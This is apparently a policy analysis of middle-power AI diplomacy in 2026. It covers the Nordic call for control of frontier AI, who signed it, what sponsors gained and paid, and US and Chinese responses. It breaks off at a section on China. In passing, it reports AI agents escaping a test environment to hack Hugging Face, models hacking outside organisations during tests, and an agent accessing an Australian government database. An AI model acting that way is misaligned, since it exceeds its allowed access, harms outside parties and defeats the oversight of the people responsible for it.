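On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by 22 leaders, at UN headquarters in New York. Singapore began its push for AI safeguards that month by signing the call. Neither Finland nor Norway had hosted a summit in the Bletchley series, and they did not try to organise one now. Instead, they released a two-page document during the week when many heads of government come to New York.

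### From warnings to a text

Støre traces the initiative to alarm inside the AI companies. On 16 September he told a Norwegian news agency that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). A former Anthropic researcher had just warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works on safety at the company, put the chance of that above 10 per cent, The Straits Times reports. Days later several company heads, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for slower development.

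These warnings came after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models also hacked outside organisations during tests. The leaders mention such cases in their preamble but name no company.

By 16 September Støre was in close contact with foreign colleagues. When he texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, he got an answer within ten minutes that Canada would join. This account comes from Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Such quick recruitment leaves little time to negotiate wording, which may be why the text leaves so many choices open. The sponsors had reason to hurry because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Washington on 24 September. Stubb told Politico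 that he hoped to build momentum and that guardrails would serve both countries' interests, according to the Greek news site Enikos.gr.

Stubb and Støre framed the problem as one of control, whereas earlier sponsors had mostly talked about safety. This was shrewd, because hardly any politician will argue in public that AI should escape human control. But talk of control also raises the question of who should exercise it. Trump answered that question the next day, when he told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control".

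### The three demands

The leaders say companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They add that qualified evaluators need "sufficient access" to assess the risks, which matters because a tester who can only chat with a finished product will miss a good deal. The word "mandatory" is odd here because the leaders address this demand to companies, which can repeal rules they make for themselves, as several did with their Seoul frameworks. Only a government can make testing mandatory in the usual sense, and none of the signatories promises to pass a law. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the demands as "binding safety measures", but the leaders did not use the word "binding".

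The call asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The last request probably helped attract governments such as Kenya's, which have more reason to fear being excluded from AI than to worry about an AI laboratory in their own country.

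Twenty governments could start sharing incident reports without anyone's permission. American companies hold much of the information, but the victims of an incident have some too. On 23 September, two days after his name appeared on the call, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The case appears in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the UN week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. However, the signatories did not say what counts as a serious incident or who would receive the reports.

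The leaders call on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". This would require someone to define the thresholds, test each new model against them, and have the authority to call a meeting when a model passes one. The leaders did none of this groundwork, and the shared thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul are still unfinished. The leaders also did not suggest what states should do once they have met.

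### What the leaders left out

The leaders did not ask for a pause or a slowdown in their joint text. In his own statement, Støre said that the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that lets people keep control of them, but the leaders did not include this in the joint text. On the speed of development, they therefore asked for less than Amodei and Altman had asked for a few days earlier.

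They also set no budget or deadline, scheduled no follow-up meeting, and named no government to lead work on an institution. Hindustan Times (2026) adds that the call is not binding and creates neither a UN agency nor a compulsory testing regime.

In the sponsors' defence, nobody could have negotiated a technical threshold in a week, and demanding a pause would probably have lost them signatures. A deadline would have been easier to agree on, and it would have made it possible to identify delays in meeting the demands, as it was when several companies were late after Seoul.

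### Who signed

| Region | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic states | Denmark, Estonia, Finland (president and prime minister), Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, Netherlands, Spain; the president of the European Commission |
| Asia and the Middle East | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
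| North America and Oceania | Australia, Canada |

The Finnish presidency counted 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The numbers differ because Finland has two signatures and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, which is not a country. Press counts vary mainly because reporters handled these two cases differently. Enikos.gr counted each signature as a country, giving 22. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. She may have excluded von der Leyen and counted Finland twice, or another country may have joined by the time the Dutch government published the text on 22 September.

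The sponsors left the list open to other leaders. A week after the launch, *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) still referred to "more than 20 leaders", so few, if any, had been added by then.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy, Poland, Japan and India did not sign. Every Nordic state except Sweden signed. Most of the governments that had sponsored earlier AI initiatives did not. Of the six countries that have hosted or are due to host a summit in the Bletchley series, only the United Arab Emirates signed. Canada, the Netherlands and Singapore signed, but South Korea, Switzerland and Austria did not.

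Some of these governments may have wanted to lead their own initiatives. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) offers this as a possible reason for the French and British absences, and their later actions support it. France convened the UN Security Council on frontier AI two days after the launch and issued its own declaration in November, while Britain said it preferred to develop standards through its G20 presidency. When governments compete for credit for a norm, they can divide the coalition needed to establish it.

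Rivalry over authorship explains the absence of Japan and India less well. ECFR's *Capability club*, a European think tank commentary written before the New Delhi summit, observed that most middle powers put innovation first and were not interested in cooperating on AI regulation, citing Japan's AI law and India's light-touch approach as examples. The Nordic call shows that by September at least twenty governments had some interest in cooperating.

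### How far the signatures reach

The twenty sponsoring states make up 10.4 per cent of the UN's 193 members. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put the tipping point at a third of all states, or about 64, so the sponsors would need 44 more. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's member governments, only eight of which signed for themselves. Even counting the other nineteen, the total would be 39 states, or 20 per cent. Canada's campaign against landmines started from a stronger position. About fifty governments agreed to its first declaration in 1996, and they were asking for a ban rather than for talks about an institution.

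The sponsors may still find the 44 states they lack, since more than 160 states have voted for resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons, and a request to explore something is easy to support. The lack of a critical state is the more serious weakness. Neither great power endorsed the Nordic call, so it has not reached even the second of the four levels of influence with either of them.

The signatories' share of the technology is harder to calculate, but the available figures set an upper limit. The UN scientific panel estimates that the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. ECFR gives the same share for supercomputing capacity, though the two estimates may rest on the same data. The signatories therefore have less than 10 per cent, because the remainder also includes Britain, France, India, Japan and South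 Korea, none of which signed. American companies own some of the machines in signatory countries, although a government can at least send inspectors into a building on its own territory.

Counting models gives a similar result. According to ECFR, American and Chinese developers released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024 and the rest of the world released 13, so the signatories' share was at most 13 of 86, or 15 per cent. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and "cutting-edge" is a wider category than frontier AI. By Schwab and colleagues' stricter test, the share is probably close to zero, since even Canada's Cohere falls below their frontier threshold.

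The signatories matter as customers and regulators, and AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticised the call on these grounds. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that politicians were losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He argued that the EU and the American government could act at once by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports.

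Part of this criticism applies directly to the European Commission, a signatory that enforces the EU's AI rules for general-purpose models. But the Commission can enforce those rules and work on a new institution at the same time. Spielkamp's plan also depends partly on American prosecutors, so it faces the same obstacle as the call.

### An agency like the one for nuclear energy

The call's signatories did not specify what kind of institution they wanted. Stubb told Politico that he and Støre preferred a new body within the UN system, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Støre made the same comparison, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But Stubb wanted to leave the question open, so that nobody would reject the body simply because it belonged to the UN. Støre said he would be encouraged to see the G7 and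 the G20 take up the work, since both are more focused than the UN.

This flexibility is unlikely to win over Washington. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that dialogue on AI "in this forum and in others" must not drift towards global governance. He was objecting to the function of such a body, so changing the venue would not remove his objection. China is more open to the idea. It had not signed the call, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that he wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". A consensus-based framework would also let China block any rule it disliked.

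The nuclear comparison has its own difficulties. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but a trained model is a set of files that someone can copy. The IAEA also had a great power behind it from the start, whereas Finland and Norway, which are not great powers, are trying to start a similar agency for AI. President Eisenhower proposed the nuclear agency in 1953, and the Soviet Union joined the United States in founding it in 1957.

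UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call on the day of its launch. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), he repeated its passage on an international institution almost word for word, but not its demands on companies. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he also welcomed a brief on loss of human control that the UN's scientific panel released the same day. The borrowed wording shows that the sponsors had given him a specific proposal to promote, but they had not changed his mind about the danger, since he had already named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats on 16 September. He cannot create an institution himself, because that decision belongs to the member states.

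Some of the companies concerned want similar measures. Altman and Amodei both used their speeches at the UN that week to ask for a global body to set AI standards. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also asked for three things close to the Nordic demands: verification that would let states see what frontier models can do, common tests for loss of control, and notification of serious incidents.

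Other executives are opposed. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an American standards body, modelled on the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to which developers could voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Some Trump officials liked the idea, but according to Reporter.gr's summary of the Wall Street Journal, it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk told the president they opposed it. If three executives could stop a voluntary American scheme, it will be much harder to win support for a foreign one with powers of verification.

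### After the launch

The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate that month. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Little of this increase can be attributed to the call, because the hacking incidents and the companies' warnings had already alarmed governments.

Several signatories later made their own proposals. Carney suggested a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits. Singapore proposed a framework convention and an incident-reporting pilot, and the pilot would put part of the second demand into practice. Both governments added detail that the joint text lacked, although Singapore was already planning its own AI safety work before it signed.

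Finland, Norway, Canada, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call of 9 November alongside France, the German news agency dpa-AFX reports in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. All five were among the twenty countries that signed the original call. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris text, which the Nordic sponsors had not persuaded them to do with theirs. In return, the five countries accepted softer wording on testing, with outside evaluation only "where appropriate". On 12 November, Norway and Britain agreed to look for ways to connect their initiatives, which gives Støre a route into the British G20 presidency.

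Finland and Norway could instead ask the General Assembly to begin work on the institution, as Austria did with autonomous weapons, where they would need a majority rather than American consent. A vote could give the new body a mandate and perhaps a budget, but could not give its inspectors access to a laboratory in California.

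## What the sponsoring states gained and what it cost them

Governments sponsor AI norms partly out of self-interest, and they are unlikely to keep supporting an initiative that gains them nothing. Middle powers could hope for prestige, investment, access to models and information, a place in later negotiations, and political credit at home. A gain counts as a benefit of the diplomacy only if it would not have come without it. The largest gain, the €109 billion of investment that France announced in 2025, is only partly attributable to the diplomacy.

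### Prestige and a place in later talks

Prestige is the most reliable gain for hosts. In DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), Konstantinos Komaitis compares an AI summit to the Olympic Games, whose hosts rarely recover their costs but keep bidding out of pride. This gain clearly comes from the diplomacy, but it fades fast. In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, called the Paris summit a success that confirmed the country's role abroad, but found that the high media attention was short-lived. France also climbed from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index in the year to September 2025, which included the summit, but the auditors cite the climb as a sign of progress in research and higher education.

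Sponsorship has also given some states a place in later negotiations, most clearly the Netherlands and South Korea. Neither was entitled to lead UN talks on military AI, but after each hosted a summit, they sponsored the resolutions that took the subject to the General Assembly and then to a meeting in Geneva. Less than eight weeks after Norway issued its call, Britain agreed to look for ways to connect the two countries' initiatives.

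Other sponsors got their presidencies by rotation. Canada and Japan drafted their AI texts while they held the G7 presidency, and Britain would have held the G20 presidency in 2027 anyway. But Bletchley left Britain with an institute that can test models, and Britain can offer that expertise as chair.

### The €109 billion announced in Paris

Macron announced the investment in a television interview on the eve of the 2025 summit. *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, published in the French technology newsletter Cafetech, concluded that the summit had become a vast promotional operation for France.

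The Cour des comptes describes the €109 billion as private investment over the coming years, mostly in data centres and computing. Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* names several backers, including the Emirati fund MGX, the Canadian investor Brookfield and the French telecoms group Iliad, which promised €3 billion. The state has a small part in the investment through Bpifrance, a public investment bank that joined MGX's project. The government also announced public measures for AI in 2025, but some of the money was not new. The Cour des comptes traced €170 million for cloud services and computing to an existing cloud strategy, and €40 million for research posts to the previous phase of the AI strategy.

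It is harder to say how much of the private money investors had already planned. The Emirati project, a data-centre campus costing €30–50 billion, accounts for 28 to 46 per cent of the total. Macron and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, signed the deal on the Thursday before the summit as part of a bilateral AI agreement (Fortune, 2025). The summit gave them a deadline and an audience, but they could have signed the deal without a hundred-country summit.

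Other projects replaced data centres that companies had planned for other purposes. LeMagIT's *Datacenters pour l'IA* gives two examples. In Bordeaux, the American company Equinix turned a planned internet hub into an AI campus. In Escaudain, in northern France, Amazon's cloud business was due to buy a site until the local authorities apparently pressed for an AI campus there instead. Another operator is to build that campus for €5 billion. In such cases France gains only what the AI campus adds beyond the data centre it replaced.

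The best guide to how much investment France would have attracted without the AI summit is Choose France, the government's annual investment summit. According to The Paypers, it drew pledges of €40.8 billion in 2025 and €93 billion in 2026, more than the event had raised from 2018 to 2025 combined. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) counts more than €110 billion in 2026 for AI and data centres alone. That exceeds The Paypers' total for all sectors, so the two figures must count different things. Alliancy's *La France s'impose dans la bataille européenne des infrastructures d'IA* (2026) points out that some of the announcements only confirmed projects from the AI summit, so adding the two events' totals would count these projects twice.

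France's electricity supply also attracts data centres, regardless of the country's diplomacy. Key4biz's *Indipendenza digitale, la Francia ci prova. E l'Italia?* stresses that this supply, which comes mainly from nuclear plants, is large and stable. The summit probably brought some investment forward and made France better known to investors. The auditors credit it with starting a shift towards private funding of computing, and they want that shift to continue. But France's spare power and yearly event for investors would have attracted many of these data centres without a declaration on inclusive AI.

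Little of what investors promised is running yet. A year after the summit, LeMagIT reported that the government had identified 63 sites, which would have 28.6 gigawatts of grid connections in total. About ten of the thirteen operators that had made promises were active on 26 of the sites, though the article's summary calls the work there "launched" and its text says only "planned". *En France, l'arrivée d'énormes centres de données bouscule les territoires* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that by June 2026 developers had secured both a site and a grid commitment for 5.8 gigawatts, a fifth of the total. That would still be a large addition, since France had only about 1.5 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025.

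The largest projects are also slow. Key4biz reports that a Brookfield executive told the Financial Times the company's northern site would get no power before 2029. Alliancy puts the first phase of the Emirati campus at €7.5–8.5 billion, well below the €30–50 billion in the headlines. Environmental groups have brought six legal challenges against the campus, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Le Monde article. Mistral has a large computing cluster in operation, but NVIDIA, which supplied the chips, says the cluster was announced at its own Paris conference, held after the summit.

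### Access to models, and credit at home

Access to unreleased models is the rarest gain. Britain's institute obtained it through agreements with companies after the Bletchley summit, but the US government has since shown that it can interrupt this access.

Hosting a summit does not by itself secure access to advanced AI models. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO access, through a company programme, to Mythos 5, a model that can find flaws in critical software. Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) recounts that the department lifted the order on 1 July after its stated reason proved overstated. France was about to host the G7 when the order came, and had hosted an AI summit the year before, but got no exemption. Summit diplomacy affected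 neither the company's decision to grant access nor the American decision to withdraw it.

Sponsors get less of an advantage from shared information. Anyone can download the International AI Safety Report, so a government that paid nothing towards it can learn as much from the text as Britain does. But Britain also has staff who have worked directly with the models, and it would probably have fewer such staff if it had not launched the institute at Bletchley.

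There is little sign that voters reward AI diplomacy. Sunak lost a general election eight months after Bletchley, and Yoon lost office within a year of the Seoul summit. Neither man lost office because of AI, but hosting a summit did not help them much. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) attributed Macron's enthusiasm for AI to his search for a legacy.

Large promises also give opponents something to measure a government against. The right-wing deputy Antoine Valentin, in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the French government in July 2026, contrasted the €109 billion with the auditors' finding that ministers had done little about AI training and adoption. He also complained that the post of national AI coordinator had stood empty for eight months. (He credits the auditors with this last point too, but they published their report before the vacancy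 ended.)

### What the sponsors paid

Diplomacy and testing cost far less than computing. The table compares some of the sponsors' spending with spending on AI capacity programmes, in approximate dollar values.

| Item | Purpose | Budget | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva summit, main event | Diplomacy | 6 million francs | 7 million |
| Canada's AI safety institute | Testing and research | C$50 million | 35 million |
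| Britain's AI Security Institute | Testing and research | £50 million (press reports, 2025) | 65 million |
| South Korea's 2025 supplementary budget, AI chips | Computing | 1.5 trillion won | 1 billion |
| French national AI strategy, 2023–2025 | Research, computing and adoption | €1.1 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Canada's 2024 budget, computing capacity | Computing | C$2 billion | 1.4 billion |
| EU "gigafactories" | Computing | Up to €10 billion | 12 billion |

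Canada set aside forty times as much for computing as for its safety institute. Even these larger sums are small by American standards, since five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Governments also spend less than they announce. The French state's €1.1 billion was a third less than it had originally promised, and by mid-2025 it had paid out only 35 per cent of that €1.1 billion.

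Some of the burdens on sponsoring states do not appear in a budget. French towns have to find land and electricity for the data centres, which face local opposition. Britain's special access to American models has made it more cautious about joining other countries' initiatives. A sponsor also uses ministers' time and allies' goodwill, and the main objection to AI safety diplomacy concerns this use of political capital.

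### Leicht's case for the national interest

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht criticizes AI safety advocates, the researchers, campaigners and funders who worry most about catastrophic risk. He says they see middle powers mainly as a way to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. They have lobbied for laws, treaties and UN "red lines" for that purpose. He thinks middle powers never had much influence over those companies and now have hardly any.

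His reasoning is partly about timing. He argues that Europe's data protection law succeeded abroad because officials built it up quietly, before companies and politicians paid much attention. Everybody now pays attention to AI. If a European rule becomes a real burden for an American developer, the company can ask its government for help, and that government can retaliate. At the UN, he sees no way for a group of countries to act against a major power's wishes.

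Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm, because American opponents can dismiss safety as a European import and governments elsewhere learn to distrust advocates who want them to use scarce bargaining power on a global mission. He says, for example, that many advocates hesitated to support European computing projects because they feared adding another competitor to the AI race.

Leicht wants advocates to help middle powers cope with AI that others build. Criminals may use AI against rich countries whose governments are less prepared than the US government. If AI takes over much of the work in a middle power, the profits may flow to American companies that its government cannot tax, leaving little to redistribute. Advocates could work on defences against misuse and on economic policy. Leicht allows that a middle power strengthened this way might one day influence AI development after all.

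The seven cases support much of this. The Trump administration declined to sign the Paris and A Coruña texts and voted against the middle powers' UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons. It endorsed the declaration of the 2026 New Delhi summit, but by then the summit's focus had moved away from safety towards innovation. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government database shows that a middle power can be harmed by a model it had no part in building. France's investment also came from pursuing its national interest, by means that had little to do with safety.

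The evidence is weaker for Leicht's claim about trade-offs. The British institute came out of safety diplomacy, and it does the kind of work on cyberattacks and biological weapons that he recommends. The Nordic leaders wrote their call in a few days, which can hardly have displaced a national resilience programme. Leicht may be right that campaigners have lost credibility with some governments, but none of the sponsoring governments has clearly lost standing by taking up their cause. Canada's critics complain instead that it has too few rules of its own.

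Leicht's verdict that regulation has failed also rests mainly on one example, the EU's AI Act. Schwab and colleagues, who set out to test his argument across twenty jurisdictions, found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. South Korea's act requires developers to assess risks, but Schwab and colleagues treat that as a separate duty. Most middle powers have therefore not yet tried the policy that Leicht says has failed. They may have held back for the reasons he gives, though many care more about sharing in AI's benefits than about its dangers.

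### Pooling what middle powers have

Under a rival strategy, middle powers would build AI together to gain more to bargain with. ECFR wants the EU to start a club with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would share research and computing. The EU would let partners use its gigafactories (very large AI computing centres) in return for a contribution and access to the partners' own machines. ECFR would leave governance until later.

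Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey go further and propose that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies such as Sweden, build frontier models together. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, and others could contribute chips or data. Distributed training lets data centres in several countries work on the same model, so no member would need one enormous site. Washington could not cut off members' access to their own model, and members would decide how to train and control it. For instance, they could reward the model for honesty during training, which a customer cannot do.

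The June shutdown and the later block on the British institute support the worry about dependence, but middle powers' record of cooperation is less encouraging. Most of the governments that had sponsored an AI initiative did not even sign the Nordic call, and signing is much easier than sharing the cost of a supercomputer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes similar trouble inside the EU, where members compete over who will host the computing and whose company will lead. In February 2025 the EU spoke of €20 billion for gigafactories. When it opened the tender in July 2026, the public share was at most €10 billion, about half of it from Brussels.

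Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that Europe has roughly a tenth of the operating AI computing power of the United States, and that nobody has shown that the newest distributed methods work at the scale of the largest models. They also accept that a partnership would not favour safety by default. Mistral illustrates this risk, since it signed the Seoul commitments but was long overdue with its safety framework.

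### Keeping a choice of suppliers

Brookings considers it unrealistic for middle powers to match the great powers at every level of the technology. It recommends "modular sovereignty", under which middle powers keep enough capacity of their own at important points that no single supplier or government can dictate terms. They would keep buying American models and use Chinese open-weight ones where that is safe. They would build their own products mainly for places such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where a buyer may care more about which country's law applies to the supplier than about the price. Governments would create the market by buying from one another.

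Britain's silence on the Nordic call is the best argument for this strategy. If Darren Jones is right that the government feared losing access to American models, a country with other suppliers could have signed more freely. But having a second supplier is limited as a safety policy, because it reduces the harm when the first withdraws but does not let anyone inspect the first supplier's next model.

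Real independence would also be expensive. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years and admits that the most plausible European and national funds provide only tens of billions. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors and is developing models for robots and industry, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so American export rules still apply to it.

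Even a modest effort may annoy Washington. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter warning countries in the American supply-chain group Pax Silica against joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings notes that the wording never mentions China and could cover a club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

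### Making market access conditional

A government can also bar companies from selling a model in its country until they show that they have tested it properly. This would let it use the size of its market as bargaining power, and it is the most direct way to enforce the "mandatory" testing in the Nordic call. Leicht thinks such rules in effect regulate development, because no company will build a separate model for each market.

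The researchers whom Schwab and colleagues review disagree about whether EU rules change the models companies sell elsewhere. Some argue that companies can sell the same model everywhere and write more paperwork for the strict market without changing the model. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market costs too much, so the code sets a global minimum for the companies that sign it. The second argument is stronger for frontier models, where a company that strengthens its safeguards for Europe has little reason to remove them elsewhere. It fails if a company delays its release in Europe or leaves the code.

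A state's influence over foreign developers also depends on the size of its market. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. South Korea's duties apply to foreign developers, but its fines are too small to matter to them. Finland could set conditions through the EU, whereas Singapore would risk losing access to the product. Developers would find it harder to ignore a group of middle powers that set similar conditions, but the group would also be a more obvious target for American trade pressure.

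### Rules and capability together

A government needs capability to enforce a rule about dangerous models, because without its own testers it has to rely on what a developer reports. Leicht and ECFR instead treat rules as something that competes with capability or should wait for it. Schwab and colleagues found the reverse problem, that almost none of the evaluation bodies they examined can act on their findings. A testing institute with legal powers would be more useful than either a law or testers alone.

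Rules can also support a domestic industry. Singapore's scheme to accredit independent AI testers creates work for local firms, and requiring outside testing would create more. Brookings's plan for hospitals and power grids also depends on rules, because buyers would pay extra for a trusted supplier mainly where regulators or security services require one.

Promoting AI safety and building an AI industry compete very little for money. If Canada closed its safety institute and moved the whole budget to computing, its computing budget would grow by 2.5 per cent. The two aims compete more for political attention. In 2025, while France was courting investors, it reduced safety to one paragraph of the summit's declaration. By the time Macron raised severe risks again with the Paris Call, investors had already made their pledges.

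## Whether the United States and China changed their behaviour

The United States and China have both changed how they treat frontier AI since the Bletchley summit. Each has official bodies that deal with its dangers, and in September 2026 the two countries agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. Middle powers had been asking for such steps for three years. But most of the changes have more direct causes than a summit, and neither country is known to have given anything up because a middle power asked.

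The table applies the four levels of influence to the period from November 2023 to early December 2026. It records only what the United States and China did, so an entry does not mean that a middle power caused that action.

| Level | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| It attends | The Bletchley series, the military AI summits and the Paris meeting of November 2026 | Bletchley, Seoul and Paris (2025); not listed in Paris in November 2026 |
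| It signs | Bletchley, Seoul, New Delhi and the first two military AI texts; neither Paris text, nor the Nordic call | Bletchley, The Hague and Paris (2025); neither the Nordic call nor the Paris Call |
| It builds | A safety institute (2023, renamed 2025), a scheme for early access to models (2026), an incident channel with China (agreed 2026) | A safety association (2025), a world AI organisation (2026), an incident channel with the United States (agreed 2026) |
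| It accepts a cost | None at a middle power's request | None known |

### The American institute under two presidents

President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to develop guidance on testing models for dangerous capabilities, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It did not mention a safety institute, but Vice President Harris announced one within NIST in a speech in London on the first day of the summit.

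The US AI Safety Institute could not compel developers to submit their models for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let it test theirs, and that October Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* made it the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for threats to national security, but they would also assess foreign models and resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published a month later, asked CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It also criticised international bodies, including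 the UN, the OECD and the G7, for producing too many burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. The institute that Harris had launched during a British summit was now also expected to protect American companies from the kind of rules that middle powers write.

Yet CAISI kept testing models. Tanner and colleagues record that in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, which raised the number of participating developers from two to five.

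On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before they release it. The order partly restores the Biden-era oversight that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier, a reversal that PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, described as a full circle. Biden had required certain developers to report their tests, whereas Trump's scheme is voluntary and rules out any licensing. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the scheme.

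The order also put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of the scheme, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing, and that the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is to decide whether a model falls under the scheme. They could not tell whether the new access would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them.

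### A shutdown and an accord

That order asked developers for early access. Ten days later, also in June, a separate export-control measure forced Anthropic's newest models offline.

The shutdown comes closer to the fourth level than anything else in the American record, because the government restrained a leading American developer at some cost to its business. Anthropic said it did not believe the restrictions were warranted, according to Capacity. But no middle power had asked for the shutdown. The sponsors wanted models held back when they were unsafe for anyone, whereas the department held these models back from foreigners, including the sponsors' own citizens. The episode shows that Washington can be willing to stop a frontier model, though it acted here on national security grounds.

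In October the administration also seems to have dropped its request that companies withhold models from the British testing institute. The concession helped Britain only by restoring access it had previously had.

On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document with no enforceable requirements. It sets out four layers of oversight: the companies' own controls, a safety team, outside auditors or evaluators, and a board committee that follows up on problems. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The White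 House was nevertheless considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord is firmer on outside scrutiny than the Seoul commitments, which all six companies had also signed. The Seoul text required them only to explain how outsiders took part, "if at all". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027. But none of the four layers includes the most demanding Seoul commitment, to stop developing a model whose risks the company cannot control.

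The accord's sponsors appear to have had the summer's events in mind. The controls that the companies are to announce include measures to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". None of the summit texts contains that phrase, and accessing systems in unexpected ways is a fair description of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

### The American position at the UN

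The United States still attends UN meetings on AI and uses them to argue against global governance. It voted against the middle powers' resolutions on military AI in 2025, sent a working-level official to the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, and told the Security Council in September that international talks must not move towards common rules. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes Trump's declaration that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation". In November he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two statements are compatible if he meant rules that each government writes for itself.

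The United States still sponsors multilateral texts of its own. Tanner and colleagues report that it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity in June 2026, at the summit of its supply-chain group, Pax Silica. Those 34 signatures are more than the Nordic sponsors had collected by the end of their first week. The United States objects to other people's drafts and to anything that might restrain American developers.

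### China's rules, institutions and vocabulary

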